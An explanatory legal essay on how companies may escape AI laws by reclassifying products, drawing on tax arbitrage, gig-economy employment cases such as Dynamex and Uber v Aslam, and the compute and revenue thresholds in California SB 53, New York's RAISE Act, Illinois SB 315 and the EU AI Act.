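# Legal definitions of AI systems that resist strategic reclassification

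## What a legal definition does and how companies get around it

A law on artificial intelligence applies only to the systems and companies that its definitions cover, so the wording of a definition decides who has duties. For example, a company might sell teenagers a chatbot as a "study helper". The chatbot remembers that a girl's parents are separating, asks her about it the next evening, and keeps talking long after the homework is done. If the local law covers only chatbots "marketed for companionship", this company has no duties under it, while a competitor that sells nearly the same software as a "friend" must comply.

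A law's definitional trigger is the wording or number that decides such a case. Here the trigger is the phrase "marketed for companionship"; elsewhere it may be a figure, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Strategic reclassification is when a company arranges a label, a product, a corporate structure or the law itself so that its activity falls outside the trigger while the substance stays much the same.

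Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. The marketing phrase is under-inclusive because it misses the study helper. Replacing it with "any chatbot that remembers earlier conversations" would cover the study helper but also an airline's booking assistant. Schuett also wants definitions to be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. He found that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements. Many cover harmless game-playing programs, and a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

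Changing a single word in a definition can change how courts and agencies read the whole statute. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and apply AI laws, gives the example of a drafter who replaces "decisions" with "outputs". It also reports that drafters often copy definitions from one law into another with little awareness of the assumptions behind them, so a gap in one statute can easily be repeated in the next.

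Frontier models and companion systems make good test cases. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, as a given law defines them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses that term, while the European Union's AI Act refers to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and identifies them partly by training compute. A companion system is a chatbot that sustains a personal or emotional relationship with its user, whatever its maker sells it as. The study helper is one, and a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can become one for a user who confides in it every night.

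### Why a line gives people a reason to cross it

Tax lawyers have thought about this problem for longer than AI lawyers have. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, describes a continuous range of transactions between two clear cases, such as an ordinary loan and an ordinary share. Wherever the legislator draws the line, the transactions just to either side of it are close substitutes, and taxpayers will shift from one to the other to get the better treatment. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, similarly observe that in law generally, a small change in someone's circumstances can produce a large change in legal treatment.

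Weisbach's main example is the American distinction between corporations, whose profits are taxed twice, and partnerships, whose profits are taxed once. The Treasury used to classify businesses by four factors that were supposed to describe a corporation, including centralised management and unlimited life. Lawyers could set up a business to have or lack each factor at will. For instance, a business could avoid "unlimited life" by providing that it would dissolve if a member died or withdrew, and the remaining members could then agree to keep it going. Firms paid for the legal work and changed their structures, and the government collected no tax as a result. In 1996 the Treasury dropped the four factors and adopted a test that depends, roughly, on whether the public can trade the company's shares. That test is harder to avoid, because a business that needs public investors cannot give up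 public trading just to save tax.

Weisbach blames the old test on a habit of looking for the essential meaning of a word like "corporation" and drawing the line there. He argues that essences are unclear at the edges and unconnected to anything the law is trying to achieve. He proposes that the law should generally treat a thing like its closest substitute, an idea he modelled formally in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000). Under this rule, if teenagers would switch freely between the study helper and the "friend", the two belong on the same side of the line. The rule needs some adjusting for companion systems, though. Weisbach judges lines by economic efficiency because he thinks most hard distinctions in tax have little purpose of their own, but a law on companion systems is meant to protect users from harm. Two chatbots could be close substitutes in the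 market and still differ in how much harm they do.

### When moving pays

The general name for this behaviour is regulatory arbitrage. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, defines it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs without unduly altering its economics. One of his examples is a company that would be better governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Restructuring is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the extra costs of the new arrangement.

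The maker of an AI system moves it outside the legal definition if the cost of the change, the profit lost on sales, and the expected cost of being caught add up to less than the cost of complying. Being caught may mean only that a court looks past the new label and applies the law anyway.

Suppose the study helper's maker originally advertised it as a "friend", and that complying with the companion law would cost $4 million a year. Rewriting the advertising would cost $200,000, and dropping the word "friend" would lose $1 million in profit. The company's lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that the regulator will ignore the new label and impose a $15 million penalty, an expected cost of $1.5 million. Relabeling therefore costs $2.7 million in total, so the company relabels. If the regulator hires more investigators and the chance of a penalty rises to 25 percent, the expected penalty becomes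 $3.75 million, relabeling costs $4.95 million, and the company complies. Complying becomes the cheaper option when the chance of a penalty reaches just under 19 percent.

A drafter can get the same result without the investigators by tying the trigger to something the company does not want to give up, as the public-trading line does. Suppose the trigger is that the chatbot remembers a user's troubles and brings them up again. The company can then escape only by removing that feature. If the feature earns $5 million a year, removing it costs more than complying, even if the regulator never challenges the redesign.

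Such a calculation leaves out other constraints on arbitrage. Fleischer lists five: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, lawyers' professional reputations, ethics and politics. He considers the professional and ethical ones almost trivial. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, adds "social license", the public's willingness to tolerate a business, and uses the ride-hailing company Uber as evidence. In 2017, after a run of scandals, London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing among other things Greyball, a tool Uber had used to evade enforcement officials in other cities by showing them a fake version of its app. Uber won the licence back on appeal in 2018, but for a shorter term than usual and with new conditions. That year New York City capped the number of ride-share vehicles and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about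 23 percent on average, which cut into what Uber gained by treating drivers as contractors. Pollman concedes that social license works as a constraint only when the public can see the arbitrage, as riders and taxi drivers could with Uber. A teenager's conversations with a study helper are private, so any public anger is likely to come late.

### Rules and standards

Drafters also choose when to settle what the law requires. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislator decides in advance what counts as too fast. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because each person and each judge has to work out what they require. People are also more likely to comply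 with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

Strategic reclassification complicates the comparison, because a precise rule that helps honest companies comply also lets evasive ones see exactly how to stay outside it. A developer who knows the compute threshold at which duties begin can plan a training run to finish just below it. Under a standard such as "chatbots that form emotional relationships with users", the study helper's lawyers would have to guess at that 10 percent, and a cautious company might comply to be safe. But the makers of a homework app that isn't meant to form such relationships would have to guess too. A company also holds most of the facts about its own system and can choose which ones to show a judge.

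Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since a rule can be elaborate and a standard can be simple. A crude rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should, and a drafter can in principle fix this by adding detail while still deciding everything in advance. Tax law offers a discouraging example. Investors used to lock in the gain on their shares without paying tax by borrowing identical shares and selling those instead of their own. Congress changed the law to treat this as a sale, but Weisbach concluded that the new law was far more complicated and probably just as easy to avoid.

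### Four moves

A company that wants to avoid a legal trigger can relabel what it does, redesign its product, restructure itself or try to change the law. Relabelling changes only the description. For example, Pollman notes that Uber presents itself as a technology company that connects riders with drivers rather than a provider of rides, which supports its claim that the drivers are not its employees.

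A company that redesigns a product to get around a legal definition changes it only as much as the definition requires. Chrysler gave a 2001 vehicle a distance between the wheels that made it a "light truck" rather than a "passenger car" under American environmental rules, which were looser for trucks. But imported trucks were subject to an extra tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to turn them back into trucks.

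Restructuring changes who owns a product or where it is located, but not the product itself. The internet radio company Pandora bought a conventional radio station so that it could count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

A company can try to get the definition itself rewritten. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI rules that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A company whose software only scores applicants for a human recruiter could then argue that the rules don't cover it.

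### How the moves might work on the EU AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the fullest attempt to predict such behaviour under an AI law. It studies avoision, conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. It lists only strategies that comply with the text of the AI Act, run against the Act's intent and make economic sense. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs, while fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Compliance costs therefore give companies a reason to stay outside the Act, and the fines give them a much stronger reason not to break it openly.

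Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act a company hopes to escape. In the scope tier, the company tries to escape all of it. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy, so a company might add what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer, a person who receives the model's advice and formally makes the decision. The company then argues that it isn't running an AI system at all. The danger remains, because people tend to over-rely on such advice. The legal argument looks strained, since the Act's definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs. Yew and colleagues' precedent for this tier is more convincing. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

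In the exemptions tier, a company stays within the Act's subject matter but claims an exemption written for a named industry, product or use. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could classify a project as research, skip the requirements, and later let the resulting data or models end up in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in the whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

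At the categories tier, a company accepts some regulation but tries to get the lighter kind. The Act lists education among its high-risk areas and requires less of general-purpose models than of high-risk systems. A company with a product for schools might therefore present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in classrooms. The study helper's maker could have reason to stress education under a companion law and play it down in Europe.

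All of these are hypotheses. The Act was still new when Yew and colleagues wrote, no court had interpreted it, and they found little documented avoision of it, so they relied on analogies from other fields and often from other countries. The analogies show that companies and governments do behave this way, but not that a given trick would work on this Act. Some of the attempts they mention failed. American courts, for example, repeatedly rejected defendants' claims to a research exemption from patent law for work that made them money. Yew and colleagues also leave lobbying out of the taxonomy, so rewriting the law appears only in a footnote on Workday.

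### Employment law as a comparison

The dispute over who counts as an employee is the best source on what companies have done to get around a legal definition and how courts and legislatures responded. Companies have the same incentive here, because an employer owes employees duties and taxes that it does not owe independent contractors, and the work can look identical whether an employee or a contractor does it. Weisbach puts this boundary in the same class as the one between corporations and partnerships, and by 1987 the American tax authority was using twenty factors to decide which side a worker fell on. Pollman argues that Uber's business model depends on keeping its drivers classified as contractors. Courts have decided such cases for decades under several different tests, and the companies involved have had good reason to look for a way around each one.

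The comparison with employment is limited because a job is a relation between two parties, while an AI system is a product. A court deciding whether a driver is an employee can ask how the company treated her, and she knows the answer and gains from giving it. One user may treat a chatbot as a tutor and another as a confidant, and its maker can change it for both overnight. A user who has come to depend on it may not want to complain. With a frontier model, the people who know how much computing power went into it usually work for the company that would owe the legal duties.

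## The tests for who is an employee and how platform companies answered them

In *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020), a California Court of Appeal case, the state accused Uber and its rival Lyft of depriving drivers of the pay and protections owed to employees. Each company classified more than 300,000 drivers as independent contractors. In 2020 a large California employer had to pay its employees at least $13 an hour, or $15.59 in San Francisco, and cover overtime, paid sick leave and work expenses. It also had to provide meal and rest breaks and pay for insurance against unemployment, disability and injuries at work. A company owes contractors none of these things. Drivers earned nothing while logged in without a passenger, and they bought their own fuel. Most such workers also fall outside collective bargaining laws, according to *Reimagining Workers' Rights in the Gig Economy* (Lee,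 2025).

The courier company Dynamex employed its California drivers until 2004, when it made them all contractors to save money. Drivers who later sued said they went on doing essentially the same work in the same way. Under the new contracts, they had to supply their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls and insurance. In their case, *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court noted that misclassification also hurts competitors that treat their workers as employees, and that government agencies put the lost tax revenue in the billions of dollars.

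### The control test

For most of the twentieth century, American courts decided who was an employee mainly by whether the hiring company had the right to control how the worker did the job. The test came from accident law, where a company's power to supervise a worker was a good reason to make it pay if the worker injured a stranger. Legislatures then used the word "employee" in wage and insurance laws meant to protect workers, and courts applied the same test to those laws.

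In the leading California case on the control test, *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), the California Supreme Court considered a grower in Gilroy that had no workers' compensation insurance for its 50 migrant cucumber harvesters. The head of each family had signed a printed form calling him a "share farmer" and an independent contractor. The families set their own hours, brought their own hand tools and split the proceeds equally with the grower, which had no supervisor in the field. The grower paid ordinary wages for harvesting all its other crops.

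The judges called the right to control the work the most important consideration and listed others for courts to weigh alongside it. A company can arrange nearly all of them in advance, and the cucumber growers had already arranged several.

| What a court weighs | How a company can change it |
|---|---|
| The right to direct how the worker does the job | Replace the supervisor with pay that rewards good work, as Borello did |
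| The right to dismiss the worker at will | Give up that right for the length of a season, as Borello's owners testified they had |
| Whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business | Have workers register a business before they start |
| Whether people in the area usually do this work under supervision | Spread the same contract through the local trade, as happened around Gilroy |
| The skill the work needs | Leave workers some decisions, such as when to pick, and call them expert judgment |
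| Who supplies the tools and the workplace | Require workers to bring their own tools |
| How long the job lasts | Offer short contracts and renew them |
| Payment by time or by the job | Pay by the piece or by a share of the proceeds |
| Whether the work is part of the company's regular business | Describe the business more narrowly |
| What the two sides believe they are creating | Print "independent contractor" on the form |

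Judges weigh the factors together, so no single one settles a case, and a factor's weight can vary from case to case. In *Borello* the court added that judges should weigh them in light of the statute's purpose, and on that basis it found that the harvesters were employees. The grower owned the land, chose the crop, supplied the water, and transported and sold the cucumbers, so it kept all the control it needed over simple manual work. The court also ruled that a business may not escape its duties by "carving up its production process into minute steps" and then denying that it controls one of them.

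So a determined court can look through this kind of arrangement. But the Court of Appeal had decided on the same evidence that the harvesters were contractors, and two of the seven supreme court judges agreed. The dissent pointed out that nobody had shown that Borello devised the scheme to avoid insurance costs. Vlasic, the only local buyer of pickling cucumbers, supplied the contract form and insisted on it, and Borello's owners testified that the families preferred it because they earned more. A lawyer advising another grower in 1988 could reasonably have said that the contract would hold.

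In *Dynamex*, almost thirty years later, the California Supreme Court found merit in two objections to tests of this kind. Companies and workers often can't tell who is an employee until a court decides, which may take years. A company can also divide its workforce into groups and vary each group's conditions with the factors in mind. No single adjustment has to be decisive, because each one shifts the balance a little.

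### The ABC test

*Dynamex* replaced this weighing with the ABC test, which several other states already used. The ruling applied only to California's rules on minimum wages, hours and breaks. In 2019 the state legislature extended the test to most of its labour law through Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), with a long list of exempt occupations. Under the test, courts start from a rebuttable presumption that the worker is an employee, and the company must prove three things to show otherwise:

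- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** the worker does work outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** the worker regularly does this kind of work in a trade or business of their own, set up independently of the company.

If the company fails any one of these prongs, the worker is an employee. Judges may consider them in any order, and the court suggested that B or C will often be easier to decide than the degree of control.

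Prong A keeps the old question about control, but the worker must be free from control in practice as well as under the contract. The court cited a Vermont case about a company that supplied home knitters with yarn and patterns. The knitters used their own machines and worked whenever they liked, but Vermont's supreme court found that the company controlled the work because the pattern dictated how to knit the sweater. A company can satisfy prong A by actually giving up control. In another Vermont case, a builder satisfied it for a restoration specialist who set his own schedule, bought his own materials and had turned down a job with the builder because he wanted to run his own affairs.

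Prong C requires the worker to have actually gone into business, so a company doesn't meet it merely by allowing its workers to take other clients. Siding installers in Virginia owned their tools, but the company that hired them had no evidence that they had business cards, licences, business phones or any other source of income, and it lost. A company can respond by hiring only people who already have these things, or by nudging workers to get them. Connecticut's highest court was more generous to a company whose car-repair appraisers had their own licences, home offices and business cards and had looked for other clients. It ruled that the state agency should not have faulted the company merely for lacking proof that they had found any.

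Prong B is the hardest to meet by redesigning the job, because it depends on what the company sells. A plumber who fixes a leak in a shop works outside the shop's usual business, but a seamstress who sews at home from a clothing company's patterns works within the company's, as does a cake decorator who works regularly for a bakery. Letting the seamstress choose her hours makes no difference. The court noted that a company may give its workers as much freedom as it likes and still treat them as employees. Not owning the equipment doesn't help either. A timber company in Maine argued that cutting trees was outside its business because it owned no harvesting machinery, but it lost because its business was buying standing trees and selling the cut timber.

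Within two months of the ruling, Weissman (2018), of Littler, an employment law firm that represents employers, singled out prong B as a concern in *The Implications of Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court*. Prong B works like the public-trading line in American business tax, because a courier company can escape it only by giving up the service its customers pay for.

A few extra words can still make prong B easier to satisfy. New Jersey's version also lets a company meet it by proving that the work takes place outside all of its places of business. Drivers and couriers work on public roads, so this alternative would have given delivery and ride-hailing companies an easy argument. The California judges left it out, reasoning that many ordinary employees now work from home.

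### One driver under both tests

In 2019, a fairly typical Uber driver might have driven her own car for about ten hours a week, sometimes with Lyft's app open as well. An expert witness for Uber testified that more than half its drivers worked twelve hours a week or less.

Under *Borello*, a judge would find evidence for both sides. The driver chose her hours, could turn down rides, supplied the car and the phone, was paid by the trip and had signed a contract that called her independent. But Uber set the fare rates, could track her location and braking, handled passengers' complaints and could cut her off if her ratings fell. Driving needs no rare skill, and Uber earned its money from the rides. Two federal cases in San Francisco, *Cotter v. Lyft* and *O'Connor v. Uber*, raised the question of drivers' status in 2015. In each, the judge left it to a jury, and the parties then settled, as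 Harper recounts in a 2025 comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online*. The *Cotter* judge wrote that jurors would hold a "square peg" and have to choose between "two round holes". The uncertainty did little harm to the companies, which kept treating drivers as contractors in the meantime.

Under the ABC test, the judge would presume that she was an employee. Uber could make some argument on prong A. It would struggle on prong C because she had no driving business apart from the apps, although the owner of a limousine firm who filled quiet hours with Uber trips might satisfy it. To meet prong B, Uber would have to prove that giving rides was outside its usual business.

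Plaintiff Magazine's *Employee or independent contractor?* describes *Garcia v. Border Transportation Group* (2018), in which courts judged a cab driver's status under both tests. The trial court applied *Borello* and found that he was a contractor. After *Dynamex*, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on his claims under the wage rules, because the company had not shown that he was engaged in an independent trade, as prong C requires. His job hadn't changed between the two rulings, and part of the difference came from who carried the burden of proof.

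### Uber as a technology company

A company that can't change its business can still dispute what that business is. Uber told the California courts that it was a technology company running a marketplace. It said its employees were the people who built and marketed the app, and the drivers were customers who used the app to find passengers. Lyft made much the same argument. An expert witness for Uber compared its platform to eBay and the ticket-resale site StubHub.

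Uber also put the argument into its agreement with drivers, which said that each side "provides a service outside the usual course of business of the other". That wording is copied almost word for word from prong B.

In the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Letter*, a brief to the Court of Appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that judges should apply prong B according to how a company defines and structures its operations, not according to their own impression of them. The argument has some merit, because any business can be described in several ways, and courts in other states have sometimes accepted the narrower description. Nevada's supreme court, for example, held that a temporary staffing agency for health workers was not their employer, because brokering workers and caring for patients are separate businesses. But if the company's own definition were decisive, the company would be setting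 the test that determines its own duties.

California judges did not accept this argument. In 2015 the *O'Connor* judge wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Many Headed Hydra of App Based Driver Classification*, that Uber was no more a technology company than Yellow Cab was for dispatching taxis by CB radio. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) called Uber's position circular because Uber counted only its technology staff as employees and then concluded that everyone else worked outside its usual business. The judge added that most industries now rely heavily on technology, so any of them could use the same reasoning to strip workers of their protections.

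### The app update of 2020

Uber also changed its product. AB 5 took effect on January 1, 2020, and a week later Axios' *Uber rolls out changes to California ride-hailing in wake of new law* (2020) reported the first changes. Passengers would see an estimated price range instead of a fixed price, except on shared rides. Uber told them the final price would depend on the actual time and distance travelled, and that they could now mark drivers as favourites. Drivers would see a passenger's destination before accepting a trip and, according to Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, could decline trips without losing their standing in its rewards scheme.

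By the time the state's lawsuit reached the Court of Appeal that autumn, drivers could also set a multiple of Uber's base fare, within limits Uber fixed. They could buy a "Drive Pass", a seven-day subscription that covered a set number of trip requests, and Uber took no further fee on those rides.

Each change addresses a question a court might ask under the older tests. A driver who sets her price and picks her trips looks less controlled, and one who pays a subscription looks more like a customer. Axios judged that Uber was giving drivers more autonomy "in practice and appearance" to protect itself. *The Hacking of Employment Law* (2017), by the legal scholars Charlotte Alexander and Elizabeth Tippett, had already discussed software built around legal tests. Software makes such changes easier because a factory that wanted to loosen its control over workers would have to retrain managers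 and reorganise shifts, whereas Uber could change working conditions for hundreds of thousands of drivers by updating an app, and could reverse the changes the same way.

In November 2020 California voters passed Proposition 22, a ballot measure sponsored by Uber and Lyft. It made app-based drivers contractors as long as the companies met certain conditions, so Uber no longer had to pass the ABC test. On April 8, 2021, Uber announced that drivers would no longer be able to set prices and that passengers would get fixed prices back, according to *Uber Rolling Back Driver Features in California* on the trade blog The Rideshare Guy.

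Uber gave commercial reasons in *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, telling drivers that cancellations by riders had risen 117 percent over the past year. When Uber matched riders with a driver who charged more than the standard fare, 80 percent of them declined and did not request another ride. Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers* cited a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that Uber was also considering hiding destinations again. A third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 percent of requests, and at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports fewer than 60 percent of requested trips were completed.

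Drivers saw it differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support* (2021), a column, treated the 2020 features as a way to win drivers' support for Proposition 22. It quoted the driver Tonje Ettesvoll saying that many who had backed the measure now felt "completely deceived". Uber's figures may well be accurate, but they cover a pandemic year and don't isolate the effect of the new features. They are also consistent with Uber having introduced the features for legal reasons. Uber tolerated the cancellations while the drivers' freedom might help it in court, and removed the price-setting five months after it no longer needed that help.

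### How the courts looked past the paper

By then the Court of Appeal had considered the redesign. In *People v. Uber*, decided on October 22, 2020, it upheld an order that barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as contractors. The companies first argued that the ABC test applied only if the state could show that they were "hiring entities", which they denied because the drivers served the passengers. The judges replied that a driver can serve a passenger and a company at once, and refused to add a preliminary step that would let companies avoid the three prongs.

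On prong B, the court looked at what the companies did. Uber and Lyft advertised for passengers, screened drivers, tracked them, could remove them for low ratings, and collected the fares before passing on the drivers' share. With the possible exception of Drive Pass trips, the companies' revenue came directly from passengers' payments for each ride. The court followed an earlier ruling that the parties' "actions determine the relationship, not the labels they use", so it gave no weight to the clause copied from prong B.

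The California Court of Appeal then considered the changes Uber made in 2020. Drivers could raise their fares only within Uber's limits. A Drive Pass gave drivers a limited number of ride requests, and requests they declined counted toward the limit. Uber hadn't shown that the passes were a significant part of its business or that any driver used them exclusively. The court accepted that the changes might have some bearing on prongs A and C, but they didn't help Uber with prong B because it still provided transportation. The trial judge had reached the same view in a footnote.

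This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the state only had to show a reasonable probability of winning. The judges did not go so far as to call the companies' position frivolous. The order was still on hold when voters passed Proposition 22, twelve days after the ruling.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result with a test much closer to *Borello*. British employment law has a middle category between the employee and the self-employed, the "worker", who is entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), Uber relied on documents in which the driver contracted directly with the passenger and Uber acted as a booking agent. The judges declined to start from those documents because Uber had written them and drivers could not negotiate them. Parliament had passed the protections for people in that position, and letting a company define a driver's status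 in its own paperwork would defeat the law's purpose.

The court looked instead at how the drivers worked. Uber set the fares and dictated the contract terms. It limited drivers' freedom to refuse trips once they logged in, and it used passengers' ratings to manage drivers. It also restricted their contact with passengers to what the ride required, so drivers could not build up their own customers. The court held unanimously that the drivers were workers. As Lee summarizes it, control by an algorithm can still be real control, regardless of how the contract describes it.

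However, two of the facts that counted against Uber in London were the fares and the limits on refusing trips, and Uber had changed both in California the year before. Judges who look at the facts rather than the contract will catch a false label, but a company that really changes the facts may still have its workers classed as contractors.

### A clause that worked, and a redesign that didn't last

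The British food delivery company Deliveroo shows how little a company may have to give up. To count as a worker in Britain, a person must undertake to do the work personally. A courier who may send someone else might not meet that requirement. According to the International Bar Association's *Gig economy*, a British tribunal was asking the EU's highest court in 2019 whether the right to send a substitute ruled out worker status for a courier at Yodel, a parcel company.

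The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain had meanwhile asked for the right to bargain on behalf of Deliveroo riders in part of north London. Shortly before the hearing in 2017, Deliveroo issued a new contract that allowed riders to appoint a substitute. The Central Arbitration Committee, which decides such applications, noted the timing but found that the right to appoint a substitute was genuine, because Deliveroo didn't police it and a few riders had used it. The union lost, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court dismissed its final appeal, which rested on the right to form and join trade unions under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges held that such a broad right to send a substitute was inconsistent with an employment relationship.

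Unlike Uber's clause, Deliveroo's gave riders a right they could actually use. But most riders had no wish to send someone else in their place, so granting the right had little effect on the company. A company can easily satisfy a legal test that depends on workers having a right they rarely use.

Spain's Rider Law of 2021 was supposed to make delivery couriers employees. Glovo, a delivery company based in Barcelona, hired some of its couriers but kept most of them self-employed on a redesigned app. These couriers no longer had to book hours in advance and could adjust the price of a delivery up or down, changes much like those Uber had made in California. Spanish labour inspectors rejected the arrangement and imposed fines of tens of millions of euros. In December 2024, Glovo announced that it would move its couriers to employment contracts. By then it had operated with the redesigned app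 for more than three years.

### What it took to move each criterion

Companies could use a contract clause to change the result only on criteria that concern what the parties agreed. Borello, Uber and Lyft had their workers sign that they were independent, and courts in California and Britain gave this little or no weight. Deliveroo's substitution clause succeeded because British law put great weight on a duty that the contract created, and because the company let riders use substitutes.

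Platform companies could change the facts about control with an app update. Within about nine months, Uber changed who set the price, who knew the destination and what happened to drivers who declined trips. Glovo made similar changes. Courts that weigh control may well count such changes in the company's favor, and the tests don't stop a company from reversing them after it wins. Prong C is harder to satisfy this way, because an app update can't give a driver her own customers.

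A company could change its result under prong B only by changing its business. The cases that the California Court of Appeal discussed show roughly how much it would have to change. Shell owned petrol stations in California and the fuel sold there, but it leased the stations to independent operators who hired and paid the staff. A court therefore held that a station manager worked outside Shell's usual business, which was owning land and fuel. The Illinois Supreme Court held that drivers were not employees of a cab company that leased them its licences for a flat fee and, apart from its liability for accidents, had no interest in how the cabs ran. Yellow Cab in California also charged drivers a flat fee, leasing its cabs by the shift, but it advertised for passengers, took their calls and sent drivers to collect them, and a court ruled that an injured driver was its employee.

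To avoid employer status the way the Illinois company did, Uber would have had to sell drivers access to its software for a fixed price and have no stake in whether they gave any rides. Drive Pass was a small step in that direction. But Uber would also have had to stop finding the passengers, setting the fares and taking a share of them, which was how it made its money.

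## Measurable thresholds for computing power, revenue and users

Some laws impose duties on AI developers whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, exceeds a set threshold. Supporters argue that developers can't easily avoid such a threshold because cutting training compute also cuts what the model can do. They see a similar limit in Uber's case, since the company could rewrite its contracts and redesign its app within months but couldn't stop selling rides. Some laws add a second threshold, such as the company's revenue or number of users.

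### The case for counting

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this approach. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training a bigger model or using more data takes more operations, and the total number of operations is called training compute. Researchers have found that models make smaller prediction errors as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models with smaller errors are usually more capable, and more capable models usually pose greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is imprecise and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

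They defend it anyway because it is practical. A company has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows beforehand roughly how much compute it will use. A cloud provider can check the figure from its own records without seeing the model's design or data. Training cost also rises with compute. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most startups.

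They argue that, for a given design and training method, a developer can't use less compute and keep the same capabilities. To stay under a test-score threshold, however, a developer might lower the model's score on one test while leaving the model nearly as capable.

Heim and Koessler want compute, a crude measure, to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and the test results should determine whether the developer needs costly safeguards. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor questioned such thresholds in 2024, added that without a filter every startup would have to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities.

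### The figures in force

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general use and built with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), further duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

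New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different thresholds, but amendments in 2026 gave it the same two figures as California, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The version the Illinois Senate passed uses the same two figures and adds a yearly independent audit requirement starting in 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

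The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, or images or video from text. The Commission excludes some models above that figure, such as one trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech.

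The United States government has no comparable figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order. A later order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

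### Training, release and internal use

A company can use a model internally for months, to write code or help train its successor, so it matters which event triggers each duty.

| Law | When training starts | When others get access | If the model stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company becomes a frontier developer | It must publish a transparency report | Large developers must plan for the risk and send the state summaries of their assessments |
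| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, but large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | As in New York | As in California | As in California, with yearly audits |
| EU AI Act | The company estimates compute before the main run and notifies the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross 10^25 | The company becomes a "provider" once it puts the model on the EU market | Mostly outside the Act |

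In all three states, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. A company can therefore use a frontier model internally without publishing a transparency report. A large developer still has to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, and it normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to send those summaries, but it has to report serious safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

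The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined "deploy" more broadly than California, including the developer's own use of the model except for purposes such as training and evaluating it. A large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol before its staff began using the model for other work. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

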